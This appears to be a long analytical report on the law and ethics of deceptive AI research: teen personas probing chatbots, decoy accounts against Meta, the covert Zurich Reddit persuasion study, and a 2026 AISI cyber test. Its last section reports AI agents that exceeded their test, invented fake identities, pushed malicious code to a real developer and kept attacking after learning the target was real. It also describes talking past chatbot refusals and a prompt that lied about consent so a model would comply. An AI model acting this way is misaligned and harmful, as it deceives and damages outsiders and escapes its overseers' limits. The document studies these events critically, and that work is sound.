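Several of the prompts in *Fake Friend* don't sound like a 13-year-old from New York. In one, the supposed teenager asks how to meet other people with an eating disorder and adds, "I'm not interested in charities or organised gatherings." The phrasing is an adult's and the spelling is British. Most of the other prompts are short, complete and correctly punctuated. The Center based the prompts on earlier research and online forums, so their topics are probably still realistic.

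Chatbots use wording to guess a user's age, so Figueira and colleagues put misspellings in their prompts. If a test is written in adult prose, the operator can fairly argue that a real teenager would have given the chatbot more signs of being a child.

OpenAI could also argue that only a tester would work around a refusal by insisting that the request was for a presentation. I don't find this persuasive, since teenagers are practiced at talking their way around rules, and the judge in New Mexico's case against Meta rejected a similar argument. A fair report would still give separate numbers for the chatbot's first answer and its answer after pressure, because they describe different failures.

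Adults posing as teenagers cannot easily reproduce the months that some teenagers spend talking to a chatbot, since even a two-hour conversation is long for a study. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. A test that sends isolated prompts to an API cannot detect this decline and may underestimate the danger to the most attached users.

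Researchers could check whether a persona is realistic by asking teenagers, with their parents' consent, to share ordinary conversations, then testing whether readers can tell the invented messages from the real ones. Teenagers would not have to discuss anything dangerous for the study. None of these three projects reports such a check.

### AI models playing the teenager

An AI model can play a teenager in far more conversations than a person can. *SAFE-Teen*'s 32,555 conversations would have taken human testers years. But its simulated teenager is useful only if it behaves enough like a real one, and research on simulated users in general gives some reason to doubt that it does.

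In *Real or Robotic?*, Ivey and colleagues (2024) had language models write the person's next message in real conversations between people and chatbots. They compared more than 100,000 simulated messages with the originals and found fairly low agreement in style and content. The models did better when the person wrote somewhat like a chatbot, and a distressed 13-year-old is unlikely to write that way.

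Naous and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping the Dialogue*, found that better assistant models were worse at imitating users. Assistants are trained to be clear, thorough and cooperative, while people leave things out and change their minds. The team trained a separate model on the human side of real conversations. When this more realistic model played the user in math and coding tasks, GPT-4o's success rate as the assistant fell from 74.6% to 57.4%.

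That 17-point drop shouldn't be applied directly to child safety. A teenager who writes vaguely might get less of the dangerous information because the request is unclear, or more because the chatbot misses the warning signs. The result does show that changing the simulator can greatly change the same chatbot's score. Safety training may also bias the results, since the model playing the teenager may soften or refuse to write the messages that matter most.

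A team can reduce the problem by having AI produce many variations and human testers repeat a sample of them in the app. If the two sets of results agree, the larger set is much more credible.

### New Mexico's decoy accounts

In 2023, investigators in the New Mexico attorney general's office posed as children on Facebook and Instagram. This involved far more bystanders than testing a chatbot, because real adults could contact the decoys. One decoy, a fictional 13-year-old named Issa Bee, rapidly attracted more than 6,700 Facebook followers, most of them men aged 18 to 40, according to the Albuquerque Journal's *New Mexico attorney general sues Meta, alleging child exploitation*. Bloomberg Government's *Meta Says Child Safety Isn't Guaranteed in New Mexico AG's Trial* summarized allegations that other decoys received sexually explicit images and posts without having shown any interest in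 them.

New Mexico Attorney General Raúl Torrez sued Meta in December 2023, claiming that it had violated the state's Unfair Practices Act by misrepresenting how safe its platforms were, and that it had created a public nuisance. Section 230, a federal law, generally protects websites from liability for what their users post. The state's Department of Justice says it avoided this defense by suing over Meta's design and conduct rather than its role as a publisher. The decoys were also part of a criminal investigation, and in May 2024 Torrez announced charges against three men who had connected with the accounts (Montoya Bryan, 2024).

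Just before the trial in February 2026, Meta called the investigation "ethically compromised". Its complaints included that the investigators had used photos of children, delayed reporting abuse material, and disposed of data from their devices, according to the Associated Press's *Trial against Meta in New Mexico*. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, also said that the photos showed real children who had not consented, and that the investigators had used "aged" accounts, a kind often hacked and resold, according to *New Mexico goes to trial to accuse Meta of facilitating child predators*. Engadget's *Meta faces another lawsuit over child safety* had reported in 2023 that the profile photos were AI-generated, though the two descriptions could apply to different accounts.

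These complaints concern how the investigators behaved, not whether the men's messages were real. Using a real child's photo could do lasting harm to a bystander, which a synthetic face avoids. An older account helps a decoy look ordinary, but if somebody stole it, its original owner is also a bystander. The missing device data is the most damaging complaint scientifically, because without complete records the other side cannot check what a decoy did before a stranger or an algorithm responded to it.

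### What the jury heard and what the judge used

Reports appear to conflict on how Judge Bryan Biedscheid treated the investigation. *New Mexico Accuses Meta of Egregious Harm to Children in Court Case*, from the Christian advocacy group Focus on the Family's Daily Citizen, says that he denied Meta's pretrial motion to exclude the undercover evidence. But in mid-March, Hughes (2026) reported in *Meta defense in New Mexico trial rebuts 'marketplace for predators' allegation* that Meta had largely succeeded in excluding most of the information about the state's civil investigation. The most likely explanation is that Biedscheid refused to exclude the evidence as a whole, then excluded much of it piece by piece.

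The judge did admit another set of test recordings. Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineering director, had filmed what Instagram showed him while he tested its safety features for teenagers. Swift and Hughes (2026), in *Section 230 plays differently in parallel Calif., New Mexico social media trials*, reported that Meta's lawyers asked him why he had been "lingering" on disgusting videos. The question challenged his method as well as his character, because a feed responds to how long someone watches, and a tester who pauses on one video may cause the next one to appear. Béjar could have answered it by pointing to a fixed rule for viewing time, written down before the test.

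In March the jury found 75,000 violations and imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, for a total of $375 million. It counted 37,500 young users under each of two claims, according to KANW's *Santa Fe jury awards New Mexico $375M in Meta child exploitation case* (2026). Meta said it would appeal.

The judge had told jurors to count people under 18 in New Mexico who used the platforms because they weren't properly informed of the risks, or who would have stayed away if they had been. Decoys could not have supplied that number, because a fictional user like Issa Bee was not a real person who had been misled. A plaintiff can use a false persona to show that a danger exists, but needs other evidence to show how many real people it affected.

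Biedscheid decided the nuisance claim himself. In August the First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) ordered Meta to pay a further $567 million into a fund, mostly for treating young people. The findings never cite the decoy accounts. Biedscheid relied on Meta's internal documents, state health surveys, and testimony from experts, teachers and former employees. One of the Meta documents, from 2019, stated that 26% of the people Instagram recommended to suspected groomers were teenagers, a figure no outside researcher could have measured with a handful of invented accounts.

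The jury gave no reasons, so the decoys may have influenced its verdict. Still, the case suggests that decoys are most valuable at the start of a lawsuit. They gave Torrez specific facts for his complaint, and the lawsuit then gave him access to records that Meta would not have volunteered.

The investigation may not be a safe precedent for academic researchers. The CFAA and the federal law on false identity documents both exempt authorized investigations by law enforcement agencies, including state ones, but universities have no such exemption. A university also cannot compel a company to hand over documents, so all its evidence may have to come from its false accounts.

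### The order on chatbots

People who test chatbots can directly use the judgment's finding that malicious and mischievous use was foreseeable and even "reasonably expected". Biedscheid noted that Meta expressed "exasperated surprise" that people were not using its chatbots as instructed, even though it had spent much of the trial explaining how hard teenagers work to get around its age checks.

By that reasoning, a company that should expect users to misuse its chatbot can't easily dismiss an adversarial test with the usual objection that the tester misused it. The finding comes from a trial court and concerns one company, so it doesn't bind judges elsewhere.

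Biedscheid ordered Meta to prevent its chatbots from engaging in romantic or sexualized interactions with New Mexico users under 18. He also barred adults from using the chatbots to simulate such interactions with a minor. He refused to appoint a monitor, leaving the state to check compliance itself or delegate this to an agency or entity of its choice. The most direct way to check would be for an adult to pose as a teenager to the chatbots again.

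The order also requires Meta to keep its Content Library, a research archive, open to qualified independent researchers. Decisions about who qualifies and which methods are ethical will be made by university oversight boards "and not by Meta", a change from letting the company choose who examines it. However, the archive covers posts on Meta's platforms, and the order does not mention permission to use false accounts.

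According to Fortune (2026), Torrez is preparing to sue an AI company over a chatbot that he says children have become emotionally attached to. Transcripts from adults posing as teenagers would probably be stronger evidence in that case than they were against Meta, because the harmful words would come from the company's own product rather than from a stranger, and the state could ask the company to reproduce the test.

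### Sexual images of minors

The order creates a testing problem that a good protocol alone cannot solve. Companies, regulators and parents all have reason to check whether an AI system will produce sexual material involving children, but in the United States, a researcher whose test produces such an image may have committed a serious crime.

Federal law punishes knowing possession of child pornography with up to ten years in prison for a first offense, and more in some cases. The definition includes altered images of an identifiable child and computer-generated images indistinguishable from those of a real minor engaged in sexually explicit conduct. A separate statute applies to obscene images of minors, including drawings, even if the child does not exist. Neither statute has an exception for research. A prosecutor must prove that the person knew what the material was, but need not prove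 a sexual or commercial motive.

Testers may be liable even if the model refuses, because these statutes also punish attempts. Typing a request for an illegal image could look like an attempt to produce or obtain one. A researcher could be charged and have to argue in court that they intended to test a safeguard. Operators also watch for such requests. OpenAI bans users who try to generate this material and reports them to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which passes reports to the police.

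A narrow defense covers someone who has fewer than three images and promptly destroys them or reports them to law enforcement, without letting anyone else see them. It helps a researcher who comes across an image by accident, but it is of little use in an experiment designed to find out whether images will appear.

The Constitution provides limited protection. In Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition (2002), the Supreme Court struck down a ban on virtual child pornography that was not obscene and involved no real child. In 2025 a federal judge in Wisconsin dismissed a charge of possessing obscene AI-generated images of minors, relying on the right to possess obscene material in one's home. The government appealed. The decision left in place charges for producing and distributing the images, and the right it relied on is limited to the home, which does not include a university laboratory.

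The federal child pornography statutes cover visual depictions, so a written conversation between a chatbot and an invented 15-year-old falls outside them. Obscenity law can apply to text, but only if the material lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value, among other requirements. Researchers have a good argument that a transcript collected under a research protocol has scientific value. Even so, once a chatbot begins a sexualized conversation with a supposed minor, the team has learned that it will do so and has no good legal reason to continue.

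Laws elsewhere can be more accommodating, though researchers might not rely on them. Canada's criminal code prohibits some written material as well as images, but it allows a defense for acts that have a legitimate scientific purpose and pose no undue risk to young people. Steel and colleagues, who worked in Canada, nevertheless tested only six of the seven kinds of harm listed in a Canadian bill. They left out child sexual exploitation material, which many people would consider the most important category, because of its legal status.

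Researchers can answer some questions without making or viewing an image. In 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory searched LAION-5B, a public list of links to images used to train image generators, for known abuse material. He automatically matched entries against databases of known images and had specialists at organizations such as the Canadian Centre for Child Protection confirm results. He identified more than 3,000 suspected entries. Researchers can use this method to learn what a model may have been trained on, but not what it will produce on request.

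### Britain's authorized testers

British law has been just as restrictive about generating images. The Protection of Children Act 1978 criminalizes making indecent photographs of children, including realistic computer-generated images. In Atkins v. Director of Public Prosecutions (2000), the High Court accepted that academic research could be a "legitimate reason" for possessing such images, depending on the facts. But that defense does not apply to making them, and prompting an image generator to produce one counts as making it.

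In November 2025 the UK government proposed an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill that would let ministers designate AI developers and child-protection organizations, such as the Internet Watch Foundation, as authorized testers. These testers could, without committing an offense, check whether a model can generate child abuse images. The scheme would also cover extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent. The government said it would convene experts to design safeguards for the testing, including protection for the staff who do it.

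The foundation, which finds and removes abuse images online, supported the change. It had confirmed 426 reports of AI-generated abuse material in the first ten months of 2025, up from 199 in the same period of 2024. Before the change, developers could act only after someone had made and shared such images.

The protection depends on designation. A university team that was not designated would gain nothing from the scheme, however good its intentions or careful its protocol, and would need written confirmation of its authority before sending any prompts. The proposal names developers and established charities, which suggests that independent academics may have to work through one of them.

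Authorization would also settle only the question of criminal liability in Britain. It would not bind a US prosecutor if the model ran on American servers, or override an operator's terms. A designated tester would be safest running a model on its own secured computers in Britain, where no operator could close the account and no image would cross a border.

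## The University of Zurich's AI accounts on Reddit

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers linked to the University of Zurich posted AI-written comments under invented identities on r/changemyview, a debate forum on Reddit, to find out whether AI could change people's minds. Nobody on the forum had agreed to take part. The researchers misled the people they were studying, whereas an adult who poses as a teenager to a chatbot misleads a company. The legal case against the researchers was weaker than the ethical one, but the public reaction stopped them from publishing.

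### How the experiment worked

Members of r/changemyview, which has almost four million users, post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. A member who finds a reply convincing awards its writer a "delta". Because deltas are public, the researchers could measure persuasion without surveying anyone.

They described their procedure in an anonymous draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025):

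1. Software filtered out posts that required knowledge of events after 2023.
2. It randomly assigned each remaining post to one of three conditions. In the generic condition, AI models saw only the post. In the personalized condition, another model first read the author's last 100 posts and comments and guessed their gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation. In the "community aligned" condition, a model trained on comments that had earned deltas wrote the reply.
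3. The models produced 16 candidate replies, and an AI judge chose one through a knockout tournament.
4. A researcher checked the reply for harmful content, and a semi-automated account posted it after a delay of at least ten minutes.

The Decoder reported a total of 1,783 comments, which earned 137 deltas. Some comments cited invented experiences. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* quoted one account that claimed to be a male survivor of statutory rape, another that criticized Black Lives Matter "as a Black man", and a third that claimed to work at a domestic violence shelter.

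The researchers also gave false information to the model that profiled users. Their prompt, which 404 Media printed in *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, stated that the users "have provided informed consent and agreed to donate their data", but none had. The claim gave the model a reason to comply with a request it might otherwise have refused.

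### What the persuasion rates can show

| Condition | Comments that earned a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Personalized | 18% | 13–25% |
| Generic | 17% | 12–23% |
| Community aligned | 9% | 5–14% |
| Human commenters | 3% | 2–3% |

The researchers concluded that AI was three to six times as persuasive as people, but only the comparison among the three AI conditions was randomized. In that comparison, profiling the people who wrote the posts, the most intrusive part of the study, made no detectable difference. If the posts were split evenly, each condition had about 160, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect of several percentage points.

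The comparison with human commenters is much weaker. Unlike the AI, people on the forum choose which posts to answer and rarely write 16 drafts. The researchers checked that the AI's speed did not explain the gap, but they could not rule out other differences. They also commented on 1,061 posts but excluded those that were later deleted, leaving 478. They don't mention doing the same for the human baseline. If people who engage with their critics are less likely to delete their posts, excluding deleted posts would make the AI look more persuasive than it was.

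The researchers also did not randomize which comments included an invented personal history, so the experiment cannot show whether readers awarded deltas for sound reasoning or because the writer falsely claimed personal experience of the topic. A delta is only a public acknowledgment of a changed mind, and nobody checked whether the change lasted.

The researchers noted that users never raised concerns that AI had written the comments. This is weak evidence that the accounts were convincing, because the forum's Rule 3 discourages members from accusing one another of bad faith. When the moderators revealed the experiment, they had to reassure members that discussing the fake accounts would not break the rule. Reddit had also removed some of the accounts for violating its terms before the researchers came forward.

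### From ethics review to legal demands

The university's ethics board reviewed the plan in April 2024 as one of four studies on using AI to reduce political polarization. According to Retraction Watch's *AI-Reddit study leader gets warning* (2025), the board called the study "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. The researchers did not comply fully with the rules, and they told participants nothing until after collecting the data.

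The researchers wrote in their draft that the board had approved the study. The university describes the board's opinion as a recommendation that is not legally binding. Both descriptions may be accurate, but a reader of the draft would have assumed the board had found the plan acceptable as it stood.

The researchers told the forum's moderators about the experiment in March 2025. The moderators complained to the university, asked it to prevent publication, and informed the forum on April 26. The CMV Mod Team (2025), in *META*, quoted the university's reply that the project yielded important insights and that "the risks (e.g. trauma etc.) are minimal". The university had formally warned the principal investigator, but said the board had no legal authority to block publication.

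Two days later, Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and announced that Reddit was preparing "formal legal demands" against the university and the researchers. Reddit banned the accounts. The researchers, who had earlier refused to withdraw the work, decided within days not to publish it. Marketplace's *Controversial Reddit AI study raises wider ethical concerns* (2025) reported that they also apologized and that Reddit said it would do more to verify that its users were human. One researcher told a colleague that the team was receiving dozens of death threats.

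It isn't clear what Reddit demanded. The Washington Post (2025) asked Lee and received no immediate answer. Neither Reddit nor the university appears to have announced the outcome of the demands or of the university's internal investigation. The apology and the decision not to publish may have satisfied Reddit.

Responsibility for the study is also disputed. The university told Swissinfo (*How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*) that the lead researcher had left in September 2024, before starting the experiment. By that account, the study had undergone university ethics review, but no university was supervising it when the comments appeared.

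### Four separate wrongs

Lee's statement ran the moral and legal objections together. They involve different rules and different injured parties, and some are much stronger than others.

The researchers admitted breaking the forum's rule against undisclosed AI. *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* quotes a moderator telling Retraction Watch that they also broke Reddit's rule against misleading impersonation. Breach of contract is therefore easy to show, but Reddit would have had the same difficulty as X in proving a recoverable loss. A wire fraud claim would be harder still, because deltas and reputation points are not money or property in any traditional sense. Reddit's best additional argument might concern computer access, if the researchers kept posting from other accounts after Reddit removed some accounts.

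The second allegation is that the researchers departed from their plan. According to the moderators, the ethics board had reviewed a study of arguments based on values, and the researchers switched to personalized arguments without consulting it again. This is mainly a matter between the researchers and the university, but it matters to others because the change introduced the profiling, so the review did not cover the part of the study that most needed it.

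The people deceived have the strongest moral complaint. In most sock puppet studies, researchers try to keep bystanders out of the experiment, but here the researchers experimented on them. These users came to argue with other people, and some changed their minds because of invented experiences. The Coalition for Independent Technology Research's *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest* (2025) adds that the researchers wronged the marginalized groups whose members they impersonated.

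The fourth complaint, about personal data, is probably the most serious legally. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives extra protection to information about ethnicity and political opinions, and the EU's highest court held in 2022 that such information can include facts that someone could infer from other data. A researcher who uses it needs a specific justification, such as explicit consent, a research exemption with safeguards, or the fact that the person has clearly made the information public. The last of these covers a user who writes about being Black, but not one whose ethnicity a model guesses from slang.

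Switzerland is outside the EU, but the GDPR can cover researchers elsewhere who monitor the behavior of people in the EU, and building profiles from their posting histories may count as monitoring. The regulation also normally requires researchers to notify people whose data they collected from another source. An exception applies if the notice would seriously impair the research, but that exception would have been hard to rely on once the data collection had ended.

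Swiss federal law also treats ethnicity and political views as sensitive. It is more lenient about information that people have made generally accessible, and it allows private researchers to process personal data if they anonymize it as soon as they can and publish nothing that identifies anyone. But a cantonal university falls under the canton's own data protection law. That is why Zurich's data protection commissioner, Dominika Blonski, told Swissinfo she first had to establish whether the university or individual researchers had run the study. She was concerned about the profiling but had not opened a formal investigation at the time.

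### The argument for breaking the rule

The researchers defended the experiment by saying that the question was too important to leave unanswered, "even if it meant disobeying the rules". People who use AI to manipulate the public will not disclose it, so a study whose participants know about the AI may not measure the danger. The researchers wrote that "an unaware setting was necessary", according to The Atlantic's *‘The Worst Internet-Research Ethics Violation I Have Ever Seen’* (2025). They also said that they had reviewed every comment and that none advocated a harmful position.

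The researchers also chose a forum where people ask others to change their minds. That choice is a partial defense, because people who post there have invited persuasion, and a secret experiment on a support group for abuse survivors would have been much worse. But members had invited persuasion by people, under rules that excluded undisclosed AI, so their invitation did not cover a program with a made-up history of sexual abuse.

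### When researchers may deceive people

Research on people normally requires informed consent, which means that participants learn what the study involves and freely agree to it. The Menlo Report adapted this principle to computing from the Belmont Report of 1979, which covers biomedical and behavioral research. Xiao and colleagues summarize its four principles:

- Respect for persons means treating people as able to decide for themselves, especially through informed consent.
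- Beneficence means maximizing benefits, identifying possible harms and reducing them.
- Justice means sharing the benefits and burdens of research fairly.
- Respect for law and public interest means, besides trying to keep a study legal, being as open as possible and accepting responsibility if something goes wrong.

The Zurich experiment conflicts with all four to some degree. The moderators and members who maintain the forum bore the burden of research meant to benefit the general public. The researchers disclosed the study afterward but stayed anonymous, which made it hard for anyone outside the university to hold them responsible. Their later reluctance to be named is understandable, given the death threats.

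Ethics boards can still waive consent. Under the US rules for federally funded research, which did not govern the Zurich team but are a useful comparison, a board must find that:

1. the research involves no more than minimal risk;
2. the researchers could not practicably carry it out without the waiver;
3. they could not practicably do it without identifiable information, if they use any;
4. the waiver will not harm participants' rights and welfare;
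5. participants will receive relevant information afterward, where appropriate.

The second requirement comes closest to the researchers' defense, because telling each poster that the next reply came from AI would have ruined that version of the study. But a study is not impracticable merely because people would refuse to join it. The moderators said they would have declined. Their likely refusal is evidence of what members wanted, and waivers do not exist to get around such refusals.

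Researchers usually meet the last requirement with a debriefing, in which they explain the deception, correct any false beliefs it created and, ideally, let people withdraw their data. Xiao and colleagues recommend debriefing users who have interacted with fake accounts, either after each interaction or when the study ends. The Zurich researchers asked the moderators for help with a debriefing, but what members eventually got was a public post naming 13 accounts. The post left out accounts that Reddit had already removed, so people who had argued with those accounts could not learn from the list that they had been part of the experiment.

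### Three conditions applied to Zurich

Xiao and colleagues set three conditions for deceptive research: researchers should use the least deceptive means available, the work should be valuable enough to justify the deception, and harm to bystanders should be minimal.

The experiment clearly fails the test of using the least deceptive means. Hiding the use of AI may have been necessary to study how people respond to AI they don't suspect, but claiming to be a rape survivor was not. The researchers could have instructed the models never to invent a personal history, and since a researcher read every comment, they could have rejected any that did. They could still have compared generic and personalized arguments, and the results would have been easier to interpret.

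The researchers could also have avoided posting on the live forum. OpenAI had already used a downloaded copy of r/changemyview discussions to test how persuasive its models were. That method can't measure how a post's unsuspecting author responds, but it can compare AI and human arguments on the same posts.

The researchers have a better case on the experiment's value. They were right that laboratory studies use paid volunteers who know they are being watched, and that results may differ in ordinary life. Christian Tarsney, a philosopher at the University of Texas at Austin, told The Atlantic that the general finding agreed with earlier laboratory experiments. Confirmation from a realistic setting would still have been useful if the design had supported it. But the human comparison was not randomized, the invented biographies made it unclear what caused the results, and the backlash kept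 the work from going through peer review. An ethics board should judge value by what a design can reveal, not by how important its topic is, and the experiment probably falls short by that standard.

Harm to bystanders is harder to measure. No one has documented a lasting injury, and the university considered the risks minimal. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, disagreed, citing members' reactions as evidence of harm. Sarah Gilbert of Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab asked whether people would still trust that they were not talking to bots, and whether the forum could serve its purpose if they didn't. Reviewing comments one at a time would not reveal this kind of harm, because comments that are individually harmless can together make members doubt one another. The experiment also reached people who only read the discussions, and the researchers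 could not find and debrief them all.

### A design with consent

If participants agree to have something hidden from them, researchers can hide whether they are talking to an AI. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), consenting participants discussed political issues with either an AI or a human, without knowing which. Partners were assigned at random, so the comparison with humans was fair. The AI shifted opinions by 8.2 percentage points more than ordinary people did and 4.6 points more than elite competitive debaters did.

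Hackenburg and colleagues also learned something about why the AI was persuasive, which the Zurich experiment could not, and they did so without anyone claiming a traumatic past. When they limited the AI to human typing speed and messages of human length, its advantage over debaters who had received extra coaching disappeared. The AI's main strength seems to have been the amount of information it could supply quickly.

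Consent also makes a proper debriefing possible. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), researchers told participants at the end whether a human or an AI had tried to persuade them. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) exposed people to false claims. Its consent form warned that information might be inaccurate, and everyone who heard the case for a conspiracy received a structured correction afterward.

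Other teams have disclosed less. Participants in some conditions of *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) knew that an assistant would use their occupation and hobbies to tailor its answers, but not that the researchers had instructed it to play down expert warnings about flooding. They received no debriefing. The researchers considered the risk low because the city and its flood barrier were fictional. That is reasonable, but the same reasoning would not apply to arguments about rape or racism.

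The Zurich researchers could reply that all these studies are artificial. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) used a setting closer to ordinary life in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They recruited 3,160 people to use a custom-built chatbot and gave them four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, the chatbot quietly argued against some participants' views on universal basic income whenever the subject fitted the conversation. Participants knew they were in a study and might encounter persuasive information, but not what the chatbot would argue.

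The covert arguments shifted opinions by 0.034 standard deviations. A single openly persuasive conversation, with a different group of participants, shifted them by 0.36, about ten times as much. One reason for the difference is that the subject seldom came up in the covert group, and 40% of that group never encountered it. The result supports the Zurich team's claim that realistic settings matter, because the laboratory method had a far larger effect, but it undermines the claim that researchers must deceive strangers to create them.

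A consenting version of the Reddit study could combine these methods. The researchers would set up a private debate forum and recruit people who enjoy arguing online, perhaps with the moderators' help. Volunteers would agree to two months in which some replies might come from AI and some might contain invented details. For each post, the researchers would randomize whether the reply came from a human or an AI, whether the AI saw a profile that the poster had voluntarily supplied, and whether it could claim personal experience. They would survey participants before the debate, just after it and a month later to see whether opinions had changed.

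That study would measure the effect of false testimony separately and would not profile anyone without permission. Its main weakness is that volunteers who know AI may be present will probably be more suspicious than ordinary users. The study could not show how long AI accounts would go unnoticed in a community that does not expect them, which is the part of the Zurich question hardest to study with participants' consent.

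## Tests in which the AI system deceived outsiders

In July 2026, while the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing an AI model's hacking skills, the model invented false identities and tried to deceive software developers who had no part in the test. No human had reviewed the identities, whereas a researcher on the Zurich team read every AI-written comment before it went online. Liability under anti-hacking and fraud laws mostly depends on what a person knew and intended, so these laws are hard to apply when software makes up the lie.

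### The July 2026 test

AISI tested how well AI agents could break into a cyber range, a simulated network built for practice. According to its *Incident Report*, it ran the test 122 times with seven models. It deliberately gave the agents open internet access, as a human attacker would have, and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. It did not tell the agents to stay off the wider internet or to avoid deceiving people. In some runs, an error in the instructions also led the agent to conclude that it could not succeed within the rules.

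Agents acted against real people or organizations in 10 of the runs. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project on GitHub, a site where developers share code. It also made fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting the code, but the maintainer refused.

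AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving the system on July 28, three days after the first of these actions, and stopped all the runs within an hour. AISI has found no resulting real-world harm, but it acknowledged that harm was narrowly avoided in several cases and that avoiding it depended on people being alert. The developers still had to deal with a fake contributor, and an outsider took the trouble to examine the code in a secure environment.

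### Why warnings didn't reliably stop it

In October, AISI (2026) published a second account of the incident, alongside Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Both organizations examined why Mythos 5 had targeted real people. In its reasoning, the model had described the developers as simulated characters in the exercise, so one explanation was that it lacked good information.

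*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested that explanation by replaying the run with simulated responses. The researchers edited the model's summary of its earlier work to include up to 16 signs that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. With all 16, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every replay, although when asked separately it usually answered that attacking would harm a real person. When the researchers also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it continued in only 3 of 25 replays.

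Anthropic found that Mythos 5 was easier to deter before it began the attack than to stop afterwards. According to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026), the model began the attack in 83% of Anthropic's replays from an early point, but in only 13% after Anthropic edited its earlier reasoning to mention possible harm to real people. Once the attack was under way, the model stopped in 5% of replays, even when the edited transcript showed that the developers were real. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

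The replays are simulations, and some models recognize this. They still suggest that a clear prohibition at the start would have made the attack much less likely, though not impossible.

### The Computer Misuse Act

The Computer Misuse Act 1990 is the UK's main anti-hacking law. It can apply to someone who acts from Britain even if the target is abroad. Two of its offenses matter most here:

- Section 1 covers causing a computer to perform a function with intent to get access to a program or data, knowing that the access is unauthorized. The maximum sentence is two years.
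- Section 3 covers an act that the accused knows is unauthorized, if they intend to impair a computer, program or data, or are reckless about doing so. The maximum is ten years. Doing an act includes causing it to be done.

Many GitHub projects allow anyone to propose changes, so a defendant might argue that the maintainer had consented to receive the code. The High Court rejected a similar argument in DPP v Lennon (2006), in which a teenager had sent about five million emails to a former employer. The court reasoned that a company that accepts email does not consent to email sent to disrupt its system. By the same reasoning, a maintainer who welcomes contributions probably hasn't consented to malicious ones.

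The act has no general defense for research, though a good motive can reduce a punishment or persuade prosecutors not to bring charges. In 2012 Glenn Mangham, a student who had broken into Facebook's systems and said he meant to report the flaws he found, was sentenced to eight months in prison after pleading guilty. The Court of Appeal halved the sentence.

In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, backed plans for a legal defense, saying the government was looking at one for researchers who find and report vulnerabilities within certain safeguards. The CyberUp Campaign, an industry group that had lobbied for the change, wants courts to weigh a researcher's intent and competence, whether the work was proportionate, and its likely harms and benefits.

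A defense of this kind would help a researcher who deliberately probes a website for flaws. It fits the AISI incident poorly because nobody at AISI had set out to test the GitHub project or report flaws in it. A team whose agent unexpectedly acts outside the planned test would need a separate rule for accidents.

### Intent and recklessness

A prosecutor would probably have to charge individual staff rather than AISI, because AISI is part of a government department and English courts presume that a statute does not bind the Crown unless it says so or clearly implies it.

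AISI's staff started the runs and allowed internet access. A US appeals court treated Perplexity's shopping agent as a tool of its user, and on that view AISI was using Mythos 5 when the model contacted GitHub. But AISI could have been using the model without intending everything it did. Its staff intended the agent to break into their own range, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that they knew about the fake accounts before the alert.

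English courts have not settled whose state of mind counts when an AI agent lies. In Quoine v B2C2 (2020), a dispute over automated cryptocurrency trades, Singapore's Court of Appeal looked at what the programmer knew. That software followed fixed rules the programmer had written, whereas no one at AISI or Anthropic wrote a rule telling Mythos 5 to invent people.

Recklessness is a more plausible theory. In English criminal law, people are reckless if they are aware of a risk and take it unreasonably. AISI knew that the agents had internet access, and it has said it judged the risk acceptable for earlier models but "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough". But it also said it had not anticipated that agents would use that access against real people. If it was unaware of that risk, it was not reckless about it.

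Even a reckless evaluator would have a defense under section 3. The offense requires only recklessness about the damage, but the accused must also know that the act is unauthorized. Someone who starts a test on their own network does not have that knowledge about an attack the agent has not yet planned. A conviction on the known facts is therefore very unlikely.

Fraud law doesn't fit the case well either. The offence under the Fraud Act 2006 requires that a person dishonestly made a false representation, intending a gain or loss of money or other property. No person at AISI made the false representations, which came from the fake accounts.

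A team that repeated the test today would be in a weaker legal position. Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges, and six of them tried at least occasionally to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 32%. Anyone who has read those figures and still gives such a model unrestricted access will find it hard to deny being aware of the risk. English courts can also treat deliberately ignoring the obvious as knowledge.

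### Negligence and the missing damage

A civil claim for negligence does not require intent. The maintainer would have to show that AISI owed a duty of care, that it failed to meet a reasonable standard, and that this caused damage of a kind the law compensates. Since 1947 people have been able to sue the Crown for its employees' negligence.

The claim would be fairly strong on the standard of care, because AISI had no monitoring built to watch the test as it ran and had not given the simple instruction that later worked in most replays. The programmer Simon Willison, writing after the fact, when such judgments are easier, called the outcome "entirely unsurprising" given the open internet access and disabled filters. There had also been a recent warning. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, AISI compared its incident to one that OpenAI had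 disclosed on July 21, four days before Mythos 5's first unsanctioned action.

AISI could answer that its settings were common practice among evaluators. That would help, but courts can find a common practice unreasonable.

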